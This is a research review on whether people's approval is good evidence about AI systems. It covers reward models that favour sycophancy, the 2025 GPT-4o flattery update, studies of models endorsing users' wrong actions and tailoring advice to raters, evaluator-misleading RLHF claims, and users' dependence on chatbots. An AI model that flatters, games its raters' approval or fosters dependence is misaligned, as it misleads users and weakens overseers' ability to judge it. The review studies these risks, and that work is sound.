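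Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's wrong answer or to replies that correct it. For each factual question, they generated and scored 64 replies of each kind. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

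In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI launched it, then began withdrawing it within days. The users' approval was poor evidence that the model behaved well, because the update had partly trained the model to get that approval.

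Most sycophancy may not come from human ratings, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to predict text and imitate example answers. This doesn't make human judges more independent of the model, because agreeableness learned from human writing still comes from people.

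Raters also vary in how much they favour agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human ratings and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral claims, visitors to a public voting site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while raters recruited across five countries to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Models given information about the person judging them can evidently adjust their answers to suit that person.

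Evidence that this training teaches models to mislead people is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that the training made models better at persuading evaluators of wrong answers. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the experiments, and could not find the effect after fixing one of them (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

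### What flattery does to the judge

Sycophancy can also make people worse judges of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are meant to take it home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

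Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic or a more critical model. After eight rounds of chat, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

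The critical model disapproved of what people had done, and the experiment had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The models were also older than today's. Still, people who used the flattering model rated it higher than others rated the critical one, even though it was a worse check on their behaviour.

### When people prefer an AI's moral advice

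People often rate moral and personal advice from AI systems above advice from other people. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts made over 1,200 evaluations of 200 replies to requests for well-being advice. They preferred replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 to popular Reddit comments on every measure, even though they often recognised the GPT replies as AI-generated. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which people found GPT-4's moral evaluations more rational, trustworthy and intelligent than human ones.

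Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advice in live chats in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers. Those making decisions were entered in a £97 lottery and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

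People rated the AI adviser as more rational and more trustworthy than human advisers by nearly one standard deviation, which would put the average AI adviser above roughly four in five human ones. The higher ratings were partly deserved, because the AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from human advisers, and gave more facts and reasons. But it also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people who found their adviser more sycophantic tended to find it less manipulative.

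When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The researchers think it was accommodating the user's point of view. So people who approved of its moderate advice would have learned little about what it would do if the money were its own.

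The advice had no clear effect on how much people donated. They gave an average of £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

Liking an AI's advice is also different from wanting it to decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that people remain reluctant to give machines moral authority, even though several studies find that they judge AI advice more balanced or empathetic. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were more willing to let AI check whether others follow moral rules than to let it make moral decisions, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motives. It is reasonable to want a checker without ulterior motives, but training an AI on approval can give it something like one, which is to please whoever rates it.

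### Trusting the familiar and fearing the strange

In another of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people replies about an imagined quarrel, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, and little difference to how much they trusted the model. Whether the reply agreed with them mattered far more. An AI system may therefore win us over more easily by expressing opinions like ours than by talking like us, at least in a single exchange. Months of conversation with a human-like system could have a different effect.

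In a further experiment, 801 people read the same kind of reply, but researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who thought a person had written it rated it more highly and trusted its integrity more, by about one point on the rating scale. Only the label differed, so this is a bias against AI. Yet the replies changed people's views of the quarrel just as much under either label. An agent can thus influence people who say they distrust it. Maier and colleagues found almost the reverse, that people admired advice that didn't change their decisions.

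Robin Hanson thinks hostility is the more serious error. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) attributes fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which grows because we know so little about future AI systems. If he is right, our disapproval is also weak evidence of bad goals. For example, if a frightened judge approves of only 20% of strange agents with good goals and 10% of those with bad ones, the judge's disapproval should lower our belief that an agent has good goals only from 50% to 47%.

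A preference for human authors over AI ones is very different from the deep fear Hanson describes, and it doesn't show how many serious worries about AI come from prejudice. We also presumably evolved to fear powerful strangers because some of them were dangerous. If we wrongly refuse to give an agent power, we can usually change our minds later, but if we wrongly give it power, we may not be able to take it back. So we can have good reason to be cautious even when our fear is almost no evidence about the agent.

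### Why successionism might spread

Human approval of AI replacing humanity may not show that this would be good. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that the view spreads because it relieves an inner conflict, whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous and build it anyway, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that it would be wonderful for AI to replace us resolves this conflict and lets them see themselves as heroes.

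Kulveit lists other discomforts that the view could ease, including sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and the wish to be on the winning side of history. People try out many combinations of existing ideas, such as that AI systems are our children, that humanity is cruel or that progress is inevitable. They tend to repeat the ones that make them feel better. Kulveit adds that AI systems may spread milder versions of the view, for instance by talking about partnership with people. An agent that did this would help shape the standards by which people judge it.

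But we can explain away almost any belief this way. Fear of AI might spread because it is exciting to belong to the few who see a terrible danger coming. Kulveit's own account could appeal to opponents of successionism because it spares them from answering successionist arguments. One reply is that successionism, unlike the rule that we stop at red lights, doesn't help anyone predict events or cooperate, so we need another explanation for its success. But many philosophical views, including some excellent ones, don't help with prediction or cooperation either.

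The account also doesn't explain why someone would choose successionism over other ways of relieving the same conflict. As Kulveit acknowledges, AI researchers more often decide that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. The account doesn't fit Hans Moravec very well either, since he welcomed our replacement in 1988, when machines capable of it seemed decades away.

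Kulveit expects the conflict to be strongest among people close to AI development and to grow as very powerful AI approaches. If so, successionists should be more common inside AI companies than outside them, and should become more common as AI improves. Finding this pattern would be only weak support, because people inside the companies also know more about AI and might favour succession for that reason.

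Even if Kulveit is right, successionism could still be true, but other people's agreement would be weaker evidence for it. If researchers would find the view comforting whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them believe it shouldn't make us much more inclined to believe it, though we would still have to answer their arguments.

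## How depending on an authority changes judgements of it

People who need an agent have a further reason to think well of it, because otherwise they would have to rely on something they think is bad. Most of the evidence concerns human authorities, such as employers, police forces and governments. Researchers usually study *outcome dependence*, which *Social Justice and Public Cooperation Intention* defines as how much someone depends on an authority that controls things they want.

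### Four ways dependence could produce acceptance

If one mining company employs nearly everyone in a town and most of the miners say it treats them well, their dependence on the company could explain this in at least four ways. They may dislike the company but hide it for fear of losing their jobs. They may be grateful to the company for paying good wages and building the hospital. They may have stopped despising the company because they can't leave, and it is unpleasant to work every day for a company they despise. Or the company may own the local newspaper, so they rarely hear about accidents.

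Suppose another large employer opens nearby and the miners no longer need the company. Whether they still approve of it depends on why they approved of it before.

| Reason for approval | What miners privately thought | What happens when they no longer need the company |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | It treats us badly | They speak up as soon as they feel safe |
| Gratitude | It has done a lot for us | They still approve of what it did, though the feeling may fade |
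| Easing discomfort | It is better than the facts suggest | Their approval falls, perhaps slowly, and they wonder how they put up with it |
| Limited information | It seems fine, from what we hear | Little changes until they also get other news |

Gratitude toward a mining company is the best evidence of the good it does, but it doesn't show whether the company also does harm. A company can build a hospital and also cause many of the illnesses and injuries treated there.

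These reasons can also operate together, and approval can come before dependence. Miners who liked the company may have bought houses in the town, while those who hated it may have moved away. So even if the people who depend most on an authority also approve of it most, dependence may not have caused their approval.

### System justification theory

The best-known version of the discomfort explanation is system justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. Jost (2021), in *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, says that people are motivated to defend the social, economic and political systems they depend on, often without being aware of it. They also want to think well of themselves and their own group. These motives are usually compatible for a rich person, but a poor person who thinks the system is fair may have to conclude that poor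 people deserve to be poor.

The puzzle is much older than the theory. In the sixteenth century Étienne de la Boétie, a French law student, asked why whole nations obey a tyrant who has only the power they give him. He suggested habit, propaganda and patronage as reasons. Jost adds that people can be receptive to the propaganda because believing it makes them feel better.

According to Jost, the motive is stronger when someone criticises the system, when the system seems inescapable, and when people feel powerless or dependent. Kristin Laurin has studied inescapability using restrictions on people's freedom. The motive competes with others, so the theory doesn't predict that people will always approve of the system. It also doesn't imply that their approval is mistaken. Jost notes that the same tendency can help preserve institutions that are just, such as democratic ones.

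In one set of experiments that Jost describes, people watched videos about homelessness. Those who thought the economic system was fair reported less sadness and pity than those who didn't, and their skin and frowning muscles showed fewer signs of distress. We would expect this if justifying a system is comforting. But people who are less upset by homelessness to begin with might also find it easier to think the system is fair.

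*System Justification*, by Jost, Liviatan and colleagues, gives examples of approval among disadvantaged people. In one American survey, more than 80% of the poorest respondents agreed that large income differences are necessary to get people to work hard. In Bolivia, researchers asked children aged 10 to 15 about their government, which people of Spanish descent then dominated. Indigenous children were much poorer than the others but approved of the government more, and were more willing to have speeches against it suppressed.

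Jost and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether the Indigenous children were hiding their opinions. They point to other studies that used implicit tests, which typically measure how quickly people associate a group with good or bad words. In those studies, many members of disadvantaged groups, including poor people and gay people, favoured the more advantaged group. Answers on these tests are harder to fake, but the tests may pick up associations that people have absorbed without agreeing with them. Someone who has seen many advertisements for a soft drink may quickly link it with happiness and still think it is bad for children.

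### Experiments on dependence and powerlessness

These examples concern poverty and low status, which are different from dependence. A highly paid executive may depend entirely on one employer, while a poor farmer who grows his own food may depend on hardly anyone.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be deferred to. Researchers had already found that people grant an authority more legitimacy when it follows fair procedures and when they like the results. In *More than fair* (2011), Jojanneke van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost tested whether depending on the authority makes a further difference.

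Three field studies covered teachers and other educational authorities, government and the police. One took place during a water shortage in California, when people needed the authorities to share out the water. In all three, people who depended more on an authority trusted it more and were more willing to defer to it and give it power. One study followed the same people over time, which gives some evidence of whether the dependence or the trust came first.

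The researchers then ran two experiments in which they made some participants more dependent on an authority than others. The more dependent participants saw the authority as more legitimate and were more willing to go along with additional requests. They also judged their outcomes more favourably, although everyone's outcomes were the same.

That last result suggests that dependence can distort people's judgement, but part of it may be sensible. The same £50 is worth more to someone with an empty fridge than to someone with savings, so the first person can reasonably be more pleased to get it. The higher ratings were statistically linked to seeing the authority as legitimate, which fits the researchers' explanation better than this one. But this kind of analysis can't show which came first, since people who are pleased with an outcome may also think better of whoever provided it.

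Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues reported five more studies in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (2015). In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor as more legitimate. In the next study, people who generally felt more powerless saw the economic system as more legitimate.

The other three studies were experiments. In one of them, as Krakovsky (2015) describes it, some participants wrote about a time when they felt powerless, while others were put in a powerful frame of mind. They then read facts about inequality, such as that working women in the US earned 17% less than men, along with two explanations. One was that the system was to blame, and the other was something like women's decisions to leave the workforce. Participants who had written about powerlessness were more likely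 to choose the explanation that made the inequality seem legitimate.

Comparing powerless people with powerful people doesn't show which group changed its views. The difference might have arisen because writing about power made people more critical, even if writing about powerlessness had no effect. The final experiment is more informative because it included baseline conditions, and people made to feel powerless still saw government as more legitimate than people in those conditions did.

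The study of employees is the least convincing, because prudence could explain much of what it found. *Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status as Sources of Status-Legitimacy Effect* (Buchel, Luijkx and Achterberg, 2021) reports that the study measured a manager's legitimacy by whether people thought they should always try to follow the manager's orders. Someone who needs the job has a good reason to agree, whatever they think of the manager. Robb Willer, one of the researchers on the employee study, told Krakovsky that people deciding whether to confront a superior probably think first about the likely consequences.

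### A government that refuses to help

Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, tested the effect of dependence outside the United States and found the opposite. They had 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia each read one of 16 versions of a story about a flood in their region and imagine that it had happened to their own family.

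In the dependent versions, the flood had damaged the family's house, and they had limited access to food and other essentials. In the others, they had lost only a car they used at weekends. The versions also differed in whether the government consulted the victims, whether it compensated everyone in need or left out farmers who had lost their crops, and whether it helped the student's own family. Students then rated seven statements, such as "I would trust this government", from 1 to 7.

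| Feature of the story | Average legitimacy with it | Average without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government compensated everyone in need | 4.31 | 3.41 | +0.90 |
| Government consulted the victims | 4.17 | 3.55 | +0.62 |
| Government helped the student's family | 4.08 | 3.63 | +0.45 |
| Family depended on aid | 3.74 | 3.97 | −0.23 |

Dependence lowered legitimacy ratings in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia but made no clear difference in France or Poland. It accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 12% for whether the government compensated everyone in need.

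The drop appeared only when the government refused to help the student's family, and dependence had no effect when the family received help. Since the average gives the two cases equal weight, dependence must have lowered judgements of the government by about half a point when it refused. This makes sense, because refusing food to a hungry family is much worse than refusing them a second car. It also suggests that dependence doesn't mainly make people excuse an authority, because then the families who needed it most should have been the readiest to excuse its refusal.

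One weakness of the disaster experiment is that the students read about a government they would never have to live under, so they had little reason to come to accept it. Mazepus and van Leeuwen also point out that people who lost a car in the story may have expected an insurance company to pay, and so may have been less disappointed with the government. The American field studies involved real authorities that people continued to need. But the disaster experiment used a much more specific kind of dependence than a memory of feeling powerless, and it tested what happens when the authority behaves badly.

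### Status, power and legitimacy in other countries

If people with little power tend to justify the system, we might expect people at the bottom of society to think it more legitimate than people at the top do. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, tested this with 12,788 people in 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder, with people who had the most money, education and respected jobs at the top. They also answered questions about whether society is fair and whether they trusted the government, courts, banks and other institutions.

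People higher on the ladder saw the system as *more* legitimate. The difference between the top and bottom rungs was about 15% of the scale, and the relationship was positive in every country. None of the circumstances the researchers tested, such as high inequality, a culture that stresses hard work, or low self-esteem, reversed it. Most of the participants were students, so the study is weaker evidence about people in real poverty. Van der Toorn was one of its many authors.

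Buchel and colleagues used surveys that asked 46,448 people in 28 countries how much people in various jobs should earn. They compared the suggested pay of company heads and government ministers with that of shop assistants and unskilled workers. On average, better-off people accepted more inequality, as self-interest would predict. But the researchers also found some support for the idea that being objectively worse off in an unequal society makes people more accepting of inequality. They did not find this for people who merely *felt* low in status, which counts somewhat against an explanation based on feeling powerless.

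These surveys are strong evidence against the claim that disadvantaged people are generally the most supportive of the system, but weaker evidence about dependence, which they didn't measure directly. A poor person may approve of society less than a rich person does, but more than they would if they had somewhere else to go.

Attempts to repeat the powerlessness studies have been less common. *A sense of power and system justification* (Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues, 2019) reports two small studies with Japanese students. Among 91 students, a general sense of power had no significant relationship with thinking society fair. When feeling powerful and feeling powerless were measured separately, each was associated with slightly more approval of society. In the experiment, 53 students recalled either influencing someone or being influenced. The powerless group averaged 3.47 on a six-point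 scale of system justification, and the powerful group averaged 3.42.

An experiment of that size would reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. It also had no neutral group. The result is therefore compatible with either a modest effect of powerlessness or none.

Culture may explain some of the disagreement. Mazepus and van Leeuwen note that the studies supporting the dependence effect were American, and that in an earlier comparison Hungarians were less inclined than Americans to justify arrangements at work. They suggest that the effect may be specific to North America or to certain settings, such as workplaces and schools. Another possible explanation is that dependence makes people more generous towards an authority that treats them tolerably, and less forgiving of one that clearly lets them down. Nobody has yet tested this by varying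 both dependence and treatment with a real authority that people can't easily leave.

### Belonging and hope

People can also approve of a system that disadvantages them because they identify with it. Social identity theory holds that people want to think well of the groups they belong to, including their country. As *Context matters for the relationship between national identity and perceived democratic quality* explains, researchers in this tradition therefore expect people who identify with their country to see its institutions favourably. Supporters of system justification theory treat strong national identity as one form of the motive to justify the system, and they expect this identity to raise people's opinion of the system more when the system is working badly.

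Brandt and colleagues also describe the view of Chuma Owuamalam and others that members of a low-status group may support a system because they expect their group to rise within it. An immigrant family now at the bottom of society might defend the country's schools and courts because they expect their children to do well there. System justification theory predicts the most approval when people aren't thinking about their group's interests, whereas Owuamalam and others expect it among people who care a great deal about their group and believe it can rise.

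The two explanations also differ about what should weaken the approval. If it comes from discomfort, giving people an alternative should weaken it. If it comes from hope, people will become critical when the promised improvement doesn't come, even if they are as dependent as before. People can approve of one part of a system and reject another. Buchel and colleagues cite a New Zealand study in which Māori trusted the government less than people of European descent did, but thought relations between ethnic groups were fairer.

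### Children and caregivers

Children depend on their caregivers more than almost any adult depends on a government. They also usually share their caregivers' genes, language and way of life, so shared origins and dependence both make them more likely to accept how their caregivers behave. Children have few other sources of information, so someone who has lived in only one family may think it normal for a father to throw plates.

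In the 1990s the psychologist Jennifer Freyd proposed *betrayal trauma theory* to explain how children cope with abuse by a caregiver. Adults usually benefit from noticing a betrayal, because they can then leave or fight back. A small child can do neither, and might get even less care after becoming angry or withdrawn. Freyd therefore suggested that children may keep the abuse out of their awareness to preserve the relationship. This differs from justifying the abuse, which would require the child to be aware of it.

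The theory predicts that people will forget abuse more often when they depended on the abuser. Some surveys by Freyd and colleagues found this pattern, but they relied on adults' own reports of what they had once forgotten. Linda Williams avoided relying on such reports by interviewing 129 women whose abuse had been recorded about 17 years earlier, when they were children. In the interviews, 38% didn't report the recorded abuse, and women who had known their abuser were less likely to report it.

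Critics, notably the psychologist Richard McNally, reply that failing to mention abuse is different from being unable to remember it. A woman may remember that her uncle abused her but not want to tell an interviewer. Some of the children were very young, and others may not have understood at the time that they were being abused, so it left less of an impression. When Gail Goodman and colleagues interviewed 175 people whose childhood abuse had led to legal proceedings, 81% reported it. So there is little support for a special mechanism that makes dependent children forget.

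It is much clearer that children can stay attached to caregivers who harm them. A child may remember all of the harm, think it was unacceptable, be angry about it and still want to go home.

Ordinary childhood also gives us a rare chance to see how people's judgements of an authority change as they come to depend on it less. Many teenagers become much more critical of their parents, and some later come to appreciate them again. But teenagers begin to earn money, meet other families, learn about the world from people other than their parents and grow more confident at about the same time, so we can't tell which of these changes their opinions.

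### Stockholm syndrome

People often use "Stockholm syndrome" to explain why someone defends a person who has power over them. The name comes from a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, in which four employees were held hostage for six days. One of them, Kristin Enmark, criticised the police and asked to be allowed to leave with the robbers. Nils Bejerot, a psychiatrist advising the police, attributed the hostages' attitude to a psychological bond with their captors without interviewing Enmark.

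Enmark later said she had feared being killed in a police assault. If so, she may have judged correctly that cooperating with the robbers was her best chance of surviving. Stockholm syndrome has no agreed diagnostic criteria and isn't a recognised psychiatric diagnosis. The evidence is mostly individual cases that journalists or doctors noticed because they were surprising. Most hostages don't seem to become attached to their captors. It is also rarely possible in these cases to distinguish affection from fear, or from gratitude for small kindnesses.

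### From human authorities to AI

The studies of teachers, police and governments apply best to AI systems that make decisions for an institution, such as those that mark exams or assess benefits claims. The people being assessed face an authority that claims a right to decide and that they can't easily avoid. But they may direct their approval or anger at the school or benefits office and hardly think about the AI.

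A chatbot that helps someone write emails is a weaker case because it claims no right to decide anything, and a user who dislikes it can switch to another within minutes. Users who become attached to a chatbot may depend on it more as they would on a friend than on a government. Dependence on AI in general could become much harder to escape than dependence on any one product. If hospitals, banks and employers all relied on similar systems, switching chatbots would barely reduce a person's dependence on them.

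The reasons people accept an authority may also differ in importance when the authority is an AI system rather than a person. Few people now praise a chatbot out of fear, but they might become more careful if AI systems monitored their work or influenced who got promoted. Gratitude for real benefits is probably common already. The discomfort explanation is the hardest to apply to AI, since the evidence for it is mixed even for human authorities, and people may feel no need to believe that a useful machine is fair.

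Relying on the authority for information about itself could matter much more with AI. A police force doesn't usually write the newspaper or answer residents' private questions about its honesty. People can ask an AI system about its maker, its mistakes and the arguments for restricting it, and many may find asking it more convenient than looking elsewhere. Its answers might be accurate, but people who rely on it for all of this information would find it hard to check them.

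The students in the disaster experiment judged the government more harshly when they needed its help and it refused. They knew what it had decided and that it could afford to help. People who depend on an AI system may judge it just as harshly when it plainly fails them, but they may not notice that it has failed if they also depend on it to explain what went wrong.

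## What is known about people who depend on AI systems

Studies of dependence on AI measure several different things. A person may use a chatbot without needing it, or rely on it so much that they would struggle without it. Their values may change as they use it. They may also come to accept a goal of the system, or of the company behind it, that they once rejected. Only this last change would directly support the claim that dependence makes people accept an agent's goals, and none of the studies reported here shows it.

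### Emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

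People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier overall. Average dependence was also low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

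Intimate conversation was not the main source of dependence. People assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who chose their own, and long conversations raised dependence most among people assigned impersonal topics.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model to create versions that did more or less to build a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, confiding in them or claiming to have feelings. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

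At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People who had the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points, and were keener on AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

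For 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would show the same pattern if attachment and enjoyment rose or fell at random. The difference between versions of the AI is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

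After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. This is a change in factual belief rather than in values, but someone who thinks an AI system can suffer has a new reason to care about what it wants.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, some for two weeks and others for a single day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move the average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. They met more people, and some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Their mood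 didn't clearly change. Two weeks after the study, they were still less lonely than the one-day group and reported using AI less.

So these users could manage without AI and were slightly better off in one respect. But Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent. A fifth of participants also dropped out before the end.

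Longer studies are rarer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI characters to talk to, for about a year. It links sustained companionship with these characters to lower well-being, partly because users spent less time with other people. The study was not an experiment, and only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so many people evidently can stop.

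Emotional reliance can also do some good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one study in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and another in which daily texts with a human peer helped more. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but did not find enough evidence to show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

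### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Thousands of users protested within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work. A student told OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and a business owner wrote of losing a creative partner without notice.

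OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before withdrawing the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

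By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this could still have been many people. If the figure counts everyone who used ChatGPT, it also understates demand, because people who didn't pay couldn't choose the model.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from both protests and the months between them. Of these, 22,879 contained at least one reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it.

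| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

The posts came from 6,270 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. A language model sorted the posts, so the percentages are approximate. Still, the protesters clearly wanted more than to get a companion back. Many objected that a company could, without asking them, take away something they had built their work or evenings around. Lai also found that protest over rights was linked to complaints about no longer being able to choose a model.

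The protesters depended on GPT-4o but did not accept what OpenAI decided about it. Dependence on an AI system can therefore set people against the company that controls it, and may also lead them to defend the system itself. One OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would "die soon". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This could happen even if the model had no wish to survive.

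But the posts don't show that anyone came to accept a goal they had once rejected. GPT-4o's best-known fault was flattery, and many of its defenders may have liked its manner from the start. They may also have been right that GPT-5 suited them less. To tell whether their values changed, we would need to know what they thought of GPT-4o's behaviour before they came to depend on it.

Some users of AI companions other than ChatGPT also grieved after an update to the companion's personality, according to a study reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

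### Dependence for judgement

People also ask AI systems what to believe, whom to blame and what to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks:

- The conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example if Claude confirmed that the user's family was spying on them.
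- The user handed moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking it to rule on whether their partner was a bad person.
- The user handed over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values, such as what to write to someone they loved.

Severe cases were rare, and even the most common, those of the first kind, appeared in only about one conversation in 1,300. At least a moderate risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked for dozens of romantic messages in a row, and Claude wrote the exact words, chose the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending each message.

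Most of these figures count conversations that *could* mislead someone or replace their judgement. Signs that this had happened were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me", but most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

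Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which a user had clearly taken on moral judgements that weren't their own. They could easily have missed some, because they saw each conversation separately, with no record of what the person had valued before, and someone whose values have gradually changed may not realise it. The three risks were more common in conversations where users seemed heavily reliant on Claude or treated it as an authority. This doesn't show whether the reliance came first, since people who are already unsure of their own judgement may be more likely to rely on Claude.

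The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values received a much smaller share. High ratings therefore don't show that people would approve of their reliance on AI if they reflected on it, since they can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed. The risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or which conversations users chose to rate.

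Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect in an experiment with 1,364 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Three groups discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, and a fourth group had no AI. By the end, people with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others.

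This change in whom people want to turn to could matter a great deal if friends are the ones who would tell them they are wrong. There isn't yet a similar change in what people think is right. The flattering AI did not make people more certain of their views or less humble about them than the neutral AI did. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not lead people to blame the other person in a quarrel any more than one with a neutral AI did. So criticism may explain some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found between flattering and critical AIs.

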